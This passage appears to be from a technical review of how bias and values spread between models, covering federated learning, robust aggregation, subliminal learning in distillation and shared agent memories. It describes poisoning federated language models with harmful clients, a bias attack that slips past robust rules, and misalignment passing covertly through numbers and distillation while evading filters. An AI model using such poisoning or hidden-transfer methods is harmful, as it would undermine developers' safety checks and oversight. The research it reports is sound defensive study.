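In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) divided US census records among 51 parties, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. Each party had 1,000 people's records for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job.

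They measured bias in two ways. The equalized-odds gap compares people whose true outcome is the same:

Δ_EO = max |P(favourable prediction | group a, outcome y) − P(favourable prediction | group a′, outcome y)|

The maximum is over all pairs of groups and both outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 60% of the men who have one and 45% of the women who do. Among people without a high income, it wrongly predicts one for 10% of men and 5% of women. The differences are 0.15 and 0.05, so the gap is 0.15. The demographic-parity gap compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction, regardless of true outcomes.

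Each party's data went into three kinds of training. In standalone training, the party used only its own records. In centralised training, one model learned from everyone's records together. In federated training, the parties used FedAvg. Chang and Shokri also ran a task on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, in which a model judged whether a person was young. The table gives the equalized-odds gap on the parties' own test data, averaged over all parties:

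| Task and groups | Standalone | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| CelebA age, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

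Federation raised accuracy in every task. On the income task, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.5%, almost matching the 78.7% of centralised training. But the gap between the sexes on that task grew by 35%, and most parties received a more biased model than they would have trained alone. On the employment and health insurance tasks, federation made the average party's model less biased.

Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm can itself introduce bias, because a centralised model trained on the same data was less biased. Their results only partly support this. For income by sex, pooling the data accounts for 0.031 of the 0.052 rise. The remaining 0.021 is smaller than the standard deviation of the centralised result over five runs (0.030). The demographic-parity gap varied much less between runs, so it is better evidence that federation has an effect, but pooling still explains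 most of the increase. The gap rose from 0.167 to 0.203 with pooling and to 0.217 with federation. In the four comparisons on health insurance and employment, the federated gap was no larger than the centralised one.

The income task may have given a different result because the mix of groups varied considerably between parties in its data, whereas the mix was similar across parties in the other two census tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the CelebA gap rose even though the photographs were divided at random.

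The results for individual parties resemble the linear model. Federation generally gave parties with a large standalone gap a fairer model and parties with a small gap a less fair one. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every party received the same model and the benefit is the standalone gap minus the federated gap.

A second measurement gives stronger evidence. In each round, Chang and Shokri recalculated the average without party i and recorded how much party j's gap changed, then added up these changes over all of training. Leaving out a more biased party tended to reduce other parties' gaps, while leaving out a less biased party tended to increase them. Local training and averaging also had opposite effects, as the linear model predicts. Local training by the least biased party narrowed its gap and averaging widened it again, while for the most biased party, local training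 widened the gap and averaging narrowed it.

Other federated algorithms gave similar results, with the gap between the sexes in income prediction ranging from 0.199 to 0.203 for FedNova, FedOpt, FedProx and Mime. SCAFFOLD lowered the gap to 0.099, but its accuracy was only 69.5%, worse than standalone training, so this doesn't show that correcting for drift removes bias.

In a further test on skin images from four medical centres, the accuracy gap between the sexes was wider at every centre after federated training than after standalone training. At one centre it rose from 6 to 13 percentage points. However, federated accuracy was also lower at all four centres, so poor training may have caused the wider gaps.

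### The parameters behind the bias

To find out how the bias spread, Chang and Shokri estimated how much each input contributed to the income predictions. Sex contributed directly, in favour of men and against women, while the contributions of other inputs differed little between the two groups. For the most biased party, the federated model relied on sex less than the standalone model did but more than the centralised one.

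Sex was one of the network's inputs, so the researchers could identify the parameters connected to it, which were 104 of 1,792, or about 6%. Local training by the most biased party enlarged these parameters, local training by the least biased party shrank them, and averaging passed the result to every party.

Multiplying the 104 parameters by 0.1 after training cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and the demographic-parity gap from 0.217 to 0.067. Accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying the same parameters by 10 raised the gaps to 0.96 and 0.78 and lowered accuracy to 67%. Changing the other parameters in the same layer had little effect on bias.

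This repair was possible because one input encoded sex explicitly. If a developer removes that input, a network may still infer sex or race from related information such as a postcode. Chang and Shokri leave how to find the responsible parameters in that case to future work. A language model has no single input for sex, so nobody can pick out the relevant parameters in the same way.

Parties can also reduce bias before they send their updates. In another experiment, each party gave more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome in its own data. Reweighting by sex lowered the income gap between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.045, with accuracy at 78.1%, but left the racial gap at about 0.52. Some of the improvement in women's results came from worse results for men. Reweighting by race lowered the racial gap from 0.514 to 0.367 and hardly changed the gap between the sexes. The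 parties therefore have to agree on which bias to reduce.

### Robust aggregation and honest minorities

A server can also try to exclude harmful updates by replacing the average with a rule that resists extreme values. Engineers call these rules Byzantine-robust because they are designed to tolerate Byzantine agents, which may send anything through malice or malfunction. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

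Suppose five agents return 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 5.0 for one parameter. Their mean is 1.12. The median is 0.2 and the trimmed mean with f = 1 is about 0.17, so the extreme value has almost no influence on either.

In the linear model, a median would keep the shared bias at 0 as long as the biased agents were a minority. But it would cancel the influence of any minority in the same way, because it depends only on the agents' numbers and not on why they differ. The 10% might be clinics with unusual patients, and their pull towards b might come from accurate knowledge about those patients.

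*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) includes a proof based on this conflict. Suppose a rule must tolerate up to 3 bad agents out of 10. If seven agents send 0 and three send 1, the three may be the bad ones, so the rule has to return 0, the value the other seven agree on. But if all ten are honest, the correct average is 0.3. Every rule that offers this protection makes the same error. An operator can reduce the error by assuming fewer bad agents, but this weakens the protection.

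Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured which honest participants lose influence by training small models on three medical datasets, each from four or six hospitals or regions, and running the robust rules when every participant was honest. In the heart-disease data, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, had only 30 patients for training. The median gave it about half the influence of an equal vote.

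In both datasets, the median discounted whichever participant's updates were furthest from the rest, and small size was not the cause. On skin images, it cut the largest centre's influence to about half of an equal share and raised the smallest centre's by more than half. This lowered balanced accuracy, which counts every diagnosis equally, from 49.6% to 44.3%. In the heart data, the median raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, so discounting an unusual participant doesn't always make the model worse.

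Weighting the median by data size creates a different problem, because one large agent can then determine the result. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the images, so the weighted median always fell on its update and the other five centres had almost no influence. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under ordinary weighted averaging. In the linear model, if one agent has more than half the data, a weighted median gives the whole population that agent's bias at full strength.

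Malkani also separated the harm done by a bad update from the harm of losing a good one. When the largest skin centre attacked, accuracy under unweighted robust rules fell by 10.9 to 13.3 percentage points. Comparison runs without that centre showed that 7.5 to 10.4 of those points came from losing its honest data, and at most 3.8 from the attack.

Centered clipping, which shortens very large updates instead of discarding them, offered the best compromise in these tests. When every participant was honest, its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the unweighted average's on two datasets and 2.5 points higher on the third. But a small, persistent bias can lie within the clipping limit. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, report that one agent deliberately sending biased updates can greatly increase the shared model's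 bias, even under robust rules, without changing overall accuracy.

### Federated language models

Recent experiments on language models have looked more at safety than at demographic bias. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B with some clients that used ordinary conversations and others that used deliberately harmful data. They then tested the shared model on harmful requests. Higher scores mean safer or more useful answers:

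| Harmful clients | Safety, pattern matching | Safety, judge model | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.8 | 75.8 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 60.8 | 20.8 | 3.18 |
| 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 | 3.18 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 7.3 | 3.28 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 7.7 | 3.34 |

With 20% harmful clients, the drop in the judge's safety score was 81% as large as with 50%. The linear model with equal pulls would predict 40%. One likely reason is that ordinary conversations rarely require a refusal, so the benign clients did little to restore the model's safety. The judge's score also does not necessarily fall in proportion to the change in the weights. Usefulness rose slightly as safety collapsed, so an operator who tracked only usefulness would have missed the problem.

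Robust aggregation hardly helped. With 30% harmful clients, plain averaging scored 14.8 on the judge's measure, the trimmed mean scored 11.4, and Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to one another, scored 20.6. Tao and colleagues restored the score to 77.1 with a classifier that recognised harmful adapter updates. They had trained it beforehand on labelled examples of harmful and benign updates, which an operator who does not know which bias to expect would not have.

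Clients can make a shared model less safe without intending to. Zhu and colleagues modelled clients that do not realise their private data contains toxic material. Ten clients trained a shared model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 rounds, on data that was 40% harmful. Afterwards, an automated attack that rewrites its prompts until one works succeeded on 77% of 100 harmful questions. The researchers' remedy uses a small classifier on the client's device to find unsafe examples, then trains the model to prefer a refusal. Much of the harmful data came from swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset, so the test was probably harsher than one using ordinary private data.

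Two studies of whether federated models serve different groups equally well reached different results. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) had user groups jointly train a model to predict their preferences, and the model was nearly as fair between groups as one trained centrally. *APPA* (2026) trained a shared language model on rewards from several groups. Averaging those rewards left the worst-served groups poorly aligned, while optimising only for the worst-served group lowered overall alignment. Giving more weight to groups that had been served badly in earlier rounds improved the worst group's result by up to 28% over plain averaging. Predicting each group's preferences may be easier than training one model that satisfies every group, since their preferences can conflict.

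Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that federated training makes such problems hard to detect because the server never sees the clients' data or their models' answers. They warn that small losses of safety could accumulate over many rounds. Their paper reviews twelve benchmarks but reports no experiment. In the linear model, the losses level off if enough clients counteract them, and grow to the harmful clients' own level if none do.

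Someone therefore has to test the shared model at the sites that hold the data. Malkani recommends that federations track results for each hospital separately. In his heart-disease data, the attack that did the least damage on average barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under unweighted averaging, but lowered its results by 9.5 percentage points under the median.

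## Values passed on through an agent's outputs

Averaging requires access to both agents' parameters, but distillation, which trains a student to imitate a teacher, requires only the teacher's outputs. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a student can acquire a teacher's preference, or even its misalignment, from text that never mentions that trait.

### Hard and soft labels

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. The picked tokens are called hard labels, and the probabilities are called soft labels. A student model that trains on the teacher's finished text gets only the hard labels.

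Suppose a teacher with a hidden preference continues a number sequence slightly differently from a student that lacks it. The figures are invented:

| Next number | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 48% |
| 87 | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 20% | 19% |

The student would need more than 900 hard-label samples from this one position before the three-point difference on 87 exceeded twice its sampling error, whereas a single soft label gives the exact figure of 33%.

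Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compare three kinds of training:

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Each token the teacher picked |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | The teacher's probability for every token |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probability for each token the student picked |

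Let π_S and π_T be the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π_S(x) over the tokens x in the teacher's text. Off-policy distillation minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(π_T ‖ π_S) = Σ π_T(v) · log(π_T(v) / π_S(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. On-policy distillation minimises log π_S(x) − log π_T(x), averaged over the tokens the student picks. In the example, this quantity is −0.10 when the student picks 87, +0.04 when it picks 51 and +0.05 when it picks 12. Training therefore makes 87 more likely and the other two less likely, which moves the student towards the teacher without using any text the teacher wrote. Some versions compare the full set of probabilities at each position in the student's text, which gives the same result on average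 with less noise.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow their procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
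3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count how often it mentions cats.

The student mentions cats more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They also found that misalignment passed from teacher to student through numbers, code and written reasoning.

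Students did not reliably acquire a preference from a teacher with a different base model, according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The failures with other pairs suggested that the numbers contained patterns specific to the model that generated them, rather than a general code for a love of owls that any capable model might have learned.

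### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same parameters. In a simplified version, let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's parameters after a small amount of training, where Δ is the direction the teacher moved. For any input, let g be the gradient of the model's output at θ₀, meaning how much the output changes with each parameter.

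The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about ε(g·Δ). If the student trains on the squared difference with a learning rate η, its first step is ηε(g·Δ)g. The component of this step along the teacher's direction is proportional to

(g·Δ)²

A square is never negative, so a small first step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. With g = (1, 2) and Δ = (1, 0), for example, the step is proportional to (1, 2). It moves the first parameter in the same direction as the teacher's training did, but it also changes the second, which that training left unchanged. If the student starts from different parameters, its gradient is different, so the expression is no longer a square and the step may move the student away from the teacher.

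The proof covers only one training step, whereas real students take hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines longer training with small networks on MNIST and attributes the transfer to persistent alignment between the two gradients. The theorem concerns only the direction in which a student moves, so it does not predict whether the student will move far enough to change its behaviour noticeably.

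### Three proposed mechanisms

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of an unrelated number such as 087. A teacher model that favours owls would then write 087 more often, and a student that learned to write 087 would become more likely to say "owl". As evidence, they showed that putting 087 in a prompt can make a model favour owls. But when Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled, the students still picked up the preference.

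Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested the idea another way. They measured how training on each of 30 teachers' data changed a student's preference for all 30 traits, then checked which measures predicted the pattern. Across twelve settings, two measures based on entangled tokens had correlations with the pattern of −0.13 to 0.44. Adding the teacher's internal change to the untrained model predicted it better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81.

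Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect instead to divergence tokens, the few positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they removed these positions from the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. The experiment locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain how training on those numbers leads a student to prefer cats.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to a model's internal activations, as Han and colleagues did for values. Blank and colleagues defined two of them:

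v_teacher = average activation with the trait prompt − average activation with a neutral prompt

v_student = the student's average activation − the original model's average activation, both with a neutral prompt

As the student trained, its change in activations became closely aligned with v_teacher. A student trained on an unprompted teacher's numbers showed almost no such alignment. Blank and colleagues then intervened on both vectors:

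| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add v_student to the untrained model | The model expresses the preference much more often |
| Undo the student's change along v_student | More than half of the acquired preference disappears |
| Remove v_teacher while the prompted teacher writes | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Add v_teacher to a teacher that has no trait prompt | Students acquire the preference |

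These tests are stronger evidence than correlations because they add or remove the proposed cause at both ends of the process. The account also explains why some preferences fail to transfer. Among 16 animals, prompts about raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs produced vectors that could not steer Qwen2.5-7B towards the animal, and students of teachers given those prompts did not acquire the preference. Because different models represent concepts in different directions, a vector from one model should be little help in predicting another model's numbers. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

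In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned 102 teachers from Pythia-160M to prefer dogs. The better a teacher's vector steered the original model, the more its students came to prefer dogs, but this association disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred dogs. The result doesn't contradict the interventions, but it suggests that testing a teacher's preference may predict transfer as well as extracting its vector does.

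### Adapters, prompts and full fine-tuning

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA adapters. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect grew and then shrank as they raised the adapter's rank, which sets how many independent directions it can change. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they updated all of the model's parameters instead of training an adapter.

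The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers using Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. At the best rank, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9% when tested without one. The untrained rate was 8.9%. Students trained with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's. A tester who uses a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a strong preference.

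In July, Feng (2026) replied in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* with experiments on the same Qwen model. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank separately, the low ranks did transfer the preference. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. They still showed no transfer with 10,000 examples, as Nief and colleagues had reported, but with 250,000 every adapter rank transferred the preference, and full fine-tuning approached the same strength as the data grew to a million examples.

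Repeating old examples raised the preference less than adding new ones. Forty passes through 10,000 examples raised it at high ranks, but not as much as two passes through 25,800 different examples did. This is expected if divergence tokens carry the signal, because repeating examples adds no new divergence tokens.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M with only 10,000 examples. The transfer depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. AdamW, the usual choice, produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates. Plain stochastic gradient descent produced transfer when its learning rate was high enough, although the effect was weaker than with an adapter. This result contradicts an earlier conclusion by Blank and colleagues that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW.

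The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Nief and colleagues | Feng | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main student | Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model | Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model | Pythia-160M, a base model |
| Source of the teacher's preference | System prompt | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Number sequences | 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | 10,000 |
| Measure | Animals named in sampled answers | Animals named in sampled answers | Exact probability of the animal |
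| Full fine-tuning | No transfer | Transfer with enough data | Transfer with plain gradient descent only |

Sampling a model's answers can miss a weak preference that measuring its probabilities can detect. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" was already rising steadily.

In Tang and colleagues' optimizer experiment, the students that acquired the preference also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss rose by about 1 to 4 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 3 to 55, so no developer would deploy them. Feng's result is more relevant to practice because he discarded incoherent models and used a model about forty times larger. Full fine-tuning therefore makes transfer harder when data are scarce, but a developer who trains on hundreds of thousands of examples should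 not rely on it for protection.

### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need a common origin. They varied the initial weights, the order of the training data, the data themselves, the size and the architecture. All the students in this comparison trained through adapters on hard labels. A run counted as a success only if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did:

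| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise among successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

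In the last row, 774 runs succeeded, while chance would explain at most about 229, so the effect does not require a common origin. But the effect is much stronger with one, and the medians leave out the 86% of cross-architecture runs that failed. Cloud and colleagues' finding that preferences do not pass reliably between unrelated models still holds for hard labels.

Soft labels, which give the student the teacher's full probabilities, weaken that protection. When the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher labeled it this way, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including two generations of Qwen. The models in each pairing needed compatible vocabularies. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

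Values can also pass between model families through ordinary prose used as hard labels. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer open-ended questions with a hidden love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject, even indirectly. Qwen3 14B, OLMo2 13B and a smaller Gemma came to favour the subject after training on the remaining answers. This is not subliminal learning in the strict sense, because those answers could still contain faint associations with the subject that any model would recognise, but the practical risk is similar for a developer who trains on another company's outputs.

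### Neighbouring traits and images

The student sometimes acquires a different preference from the teacher's. In the Stalin experiment, some students came to like Lenin. Zhao and Zhong found the same effect with colours, animals, cities and trees. Numbers from a teacher that loved emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56.4% at least one of those traits came from the same group, such as the same family of colours.

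Zhao and Zhong measured gains as ratios, so an answer that rises from 0.1% to 0.4% counts for more than one that rises from 20% to 30%. This could favour rare answers, but the pattern remained when they compared final probabilities instead. It also appeared when the teachers wrote names of chemical elements, solutions to mathematics problems or Python code. A test that covers only the teacher's known preference could therefore miss most of what the student has acquired.

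In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers alone and then examined how they represented images. The students were copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's preference. An image generator also produced more cats when its prompts were encoded by a student whose teacher preferred cats. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of cat images rose by 8.9 percentage points. The generated images hardly changed when the teacher preferred a colour or an art style.

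Some students in the same study evidently learned to think of cats without learning their teacher's attitude to them. Their teachers had prompts telling them to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these teachers' students named a cat in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Subliminal learning did transmit attitudes to the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teachers loved it and in only 3% if their teachers hated it. Experiments that use only loving teachers therefore cannot show whether students have learned the attitude or just the topic.

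### Misalignment under on-policy distillation

Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment, which matters more than a harmless love of cats, passes on in the same way. They fine-tuned teachers to give bad answers of one narrow kind, such as harmful medical advice or misleading critiques about sport. The students started from the same aligned model as the teachers and trained on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts about many other subjects, after a language model had removed any misaligned answers.

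With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave coherent but misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions, and the teachers to 83.3%. The students' rates depended on both the method and the training prompts:

| Training prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Off-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 57.6% | 67.2% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 25.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% |

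On general requests, on-policy distillation passed on 79% of the teachers' additional misalignment, although the students were not trained on any text written by the teachers. Supervised fine-tuning passed on less, at 66%. One possible reason is that in on-policy distillation the teacher corrects text the student is likely to produce anyway, so the corrections affect the student's normal behaviour more directly.

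Students trained on mathematics problems picked up much less misalignment, even though they saw more than six times as many problems in each pass. Their misalignment still rose from 6.7% to about 25% or more. Off-policy distillation produced 21.8% misalignment even when the text consisted of the dataset's own correct solutions and the teacher supplied only probabilities. A developer who uses a misaligned specialist only to teach mathematics may therefore pass on some of its misalignment.

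Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's influence from that of the text by having one misaligned model write the answers and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities. In Qwen3-14B, students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when the text came from a model with the same fault, and 51.7% when it came from a model misaligned on sports summaries. With a teacher misaligned on sports summaries, the rates were only 12.8% and 16.4%. The teacher's probabilities largely determined which kinds of question drew misaligned answers, while the text affected how much misalignment the students picked up.

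Good behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. When an aligned teacher trained misaligned students on general prompts, all three methods reduced misalignment to near the original model's level. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive safety training before the experiment may make good behaviour easier to restore than to remove. The misaligned teachers had all been made that way on purpose, to a degree that a developer would probably notice, so the experiments don't show how much a slightly flawed teacher would pass on.

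### How laboratories combine specialist models

Several laboratories now use on-policy distillation to combine specialists into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes experts for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each expert learns from examples and then from rewards, and a single student learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used the full-vocabulary probabilities of more than ten teachers. The survey lists similar methods for MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

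*Motif 3* (2026) reports a version with seven specialist teachers. Like the form Askin and colleagues tested, it uses only the teacher's probability for each token the student picked. The developers sent each prompt to the specialist for its subject and used the teachers' probabilities as the student's only reward.

Some developers use the method to pass on values deliberately. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve teachers, including specialists in human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer) as well as mathematics and coding. Each prompt goes to only one teacher, so the safety specialist has no influence on how the student answers a coding prompt. If the coding specialist has become less cautious, the student could learn that along with the skill.

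Skills pass very well through an agent's outputs. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a student that began as a merge of six specialists and then trained on their probabilities kept 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The method requires every specialist to descend from the same model as the student. Subliminal learning is strongest under the same condition, so this setup also makes it easier for unintended traits to transfer. The 97.0% covers only the gains that the developers set out to combine.

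### Filtering and masking as defences

Removing harmful or suspicious examples before training did not prevent misalignment in two studies. During on-policy distillation, Askin and colleagues had a language model discard the student's misaligned answers before each update. The filter removed 15–20% of the text, but after three passes the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter. They also cite a study of reward hacking in production systems, in which removing every episode of cheating did not prevent later misalignment.

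Tang and colleagues' filter removed about a quarter of what the students wrote, mostly because the text mentioned the favoured animal or used a word associated with it. A larger model then searched the remaining text for even subtle references to the animal and found them in 0.29% of passages, compared with 0.09% in the control students' text. The students still acquired the preference, because the teacher's probabilities favoured the animal at positions where the student had written something else.

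Another of their experiments shows why filtering can fail even when the student receives only hard labels. They counted how often each number came first in the answers of a biased Pythia teacher. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from those frequencies, which left no meaningful order within any sequence. Students trained on the result still acquired 40–92% of the preference that the teacher's real sequences passed on. In OLMo the share was 5–36%, so the order of the numbers evidently matters more in some models. A filter that judges one example at a time cannot detect a signal that exists only in the frequencies across thousands of examples.

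Token masking keeps the text but leaves selected tokens out of the training loss. Schrodi and colleagues removed most of the effect by masking divergence tokens, but finding those tokens requires comparing teachers with different traits, so one needs some idea of which traits to compare. Tang and colleagues masked the names of ten animals in a version of on-policy distillation that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, and transfer dropped sharply. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, possibly through related words that they had not masked. Almost none remained between Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M.

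Masking of this kind works only if the developer already knows which trait to look for. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* describes the same limitation in another effective defence, and adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training process will transfer. Amjith and colleagues partly address this problem with a method called a weight lens, which translates the changes in a student's parameters into the words they make more likely. It identified the trait of nearly every student without using the training data. However, each student had only one simple trait, involving something like an animal or a colour, which is much easier to recognise than a general disposition to give harmful advice.

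Testing the teacher beforehand helps, but its score only partly predicts what its students will acquire. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on articles that mentioned how popular bears are. Moving these remarks from the end of each article to the beginning left the teachers' preference about the same but substantially reduced what their students acquired. Putting the remarks in the first person made the teachers' preference stronger and the students' weaker.

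The choice of training data can transmit a trait even if the teacher writes none of it. Feng reproduced a method that starts from ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and measures how much a prompt about loving owls changes a model's preference between them. If the model is three times as likely to give the better answer as the worse one with the prompt, and twice as likely without it, the pair scores log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. A student trained on the highest-scoring 5% of pairs began to put owls in its stories. This selection was deliberate and extreme, but the result means that a developer who uses one model to filter another's training data also has to consider the filtering model's preferences.

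## Shared memories, written skills and agent "genes"

Agents can also write down what they have learned and share the text, which leaves their parameters unchanged. One agent records a lesson in a shared memory store, and others read it when they face a similar task.

### The path of one lesson

The coding agent from the running example shows how a lesson travels, and each step involves a value judgement:

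| Step | In the example | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Act | An agent upgrades a library. Its sweeping patch breaks the login page, so it rolls back and changes only the two failing calls. | Which solutions to try |
| Evaluate | An evaluator scores the sweeping patch 0 and the small one 1. | What counts as success |
| Write | A language model writes: "Change only the calls that fail. Do not rewrite modules." | What to recommend and what to warn against |
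| Store | The store accepts the lesson and may merge it with similar ones. | Which lessons are worth keeping |
| Retrieve | A second agent searches for help with its own upgrade and finds the lesson. | Which lessons count as relevant |
| Apply | The second agent makes a small patch. | How far to follow the lesson if the user wants something else |

The lesson generalizes too far, because one failed sweeping patch doesn't show that rewriting a module is always wrong. If the second agent's user wants a badly written module replaced, the lesson pushes the agent towards a patch the user doesn't want.

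A preference can also enter the store even if it isn't written in any lesson. If the evaluator gives extra marks for long explanations, the store fills up with long-winded examples, and agents that read them may start to write the same way.

### The Genome Evolution Protocol

EvoMap is a company that runs an exchange where agents publish and fetch written experience. In EvoMap's *Genome Evolution Protocol (GEP)*, a product page, the company claims that the best solutions survive by "natural selection" and that agents built on different models can inherit them. The specification, *Protocol Overview*, defines two main kinds of record. A Gene is a reusable strategy for one type of problem, and a Capsule is a specific solution that an agent reached by applying a Gene. The coding lesson might look like this:

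| Record | Field | Invented contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Signals | "error", "failed" |
| Gene | Preconditions | The tests passed before the upgrade |
| Gene | Strategy | Reproduce the failure, change only the failing calls, run the tests |
| Gene | Constraints | At most 5 files, and no changes to the version history |
| Gene | Validation | `npm test` |
| Capsule | Trigger | The error that the agent met |
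| Capsule | Solution | The changed code, with a summary |
| Capsule | Blast radius | 2 files, 14 lines |
| Capsule | Outcome | Success, score 0.95, three successes in a row |
| Capsule | Environment | Software versions and operating system |

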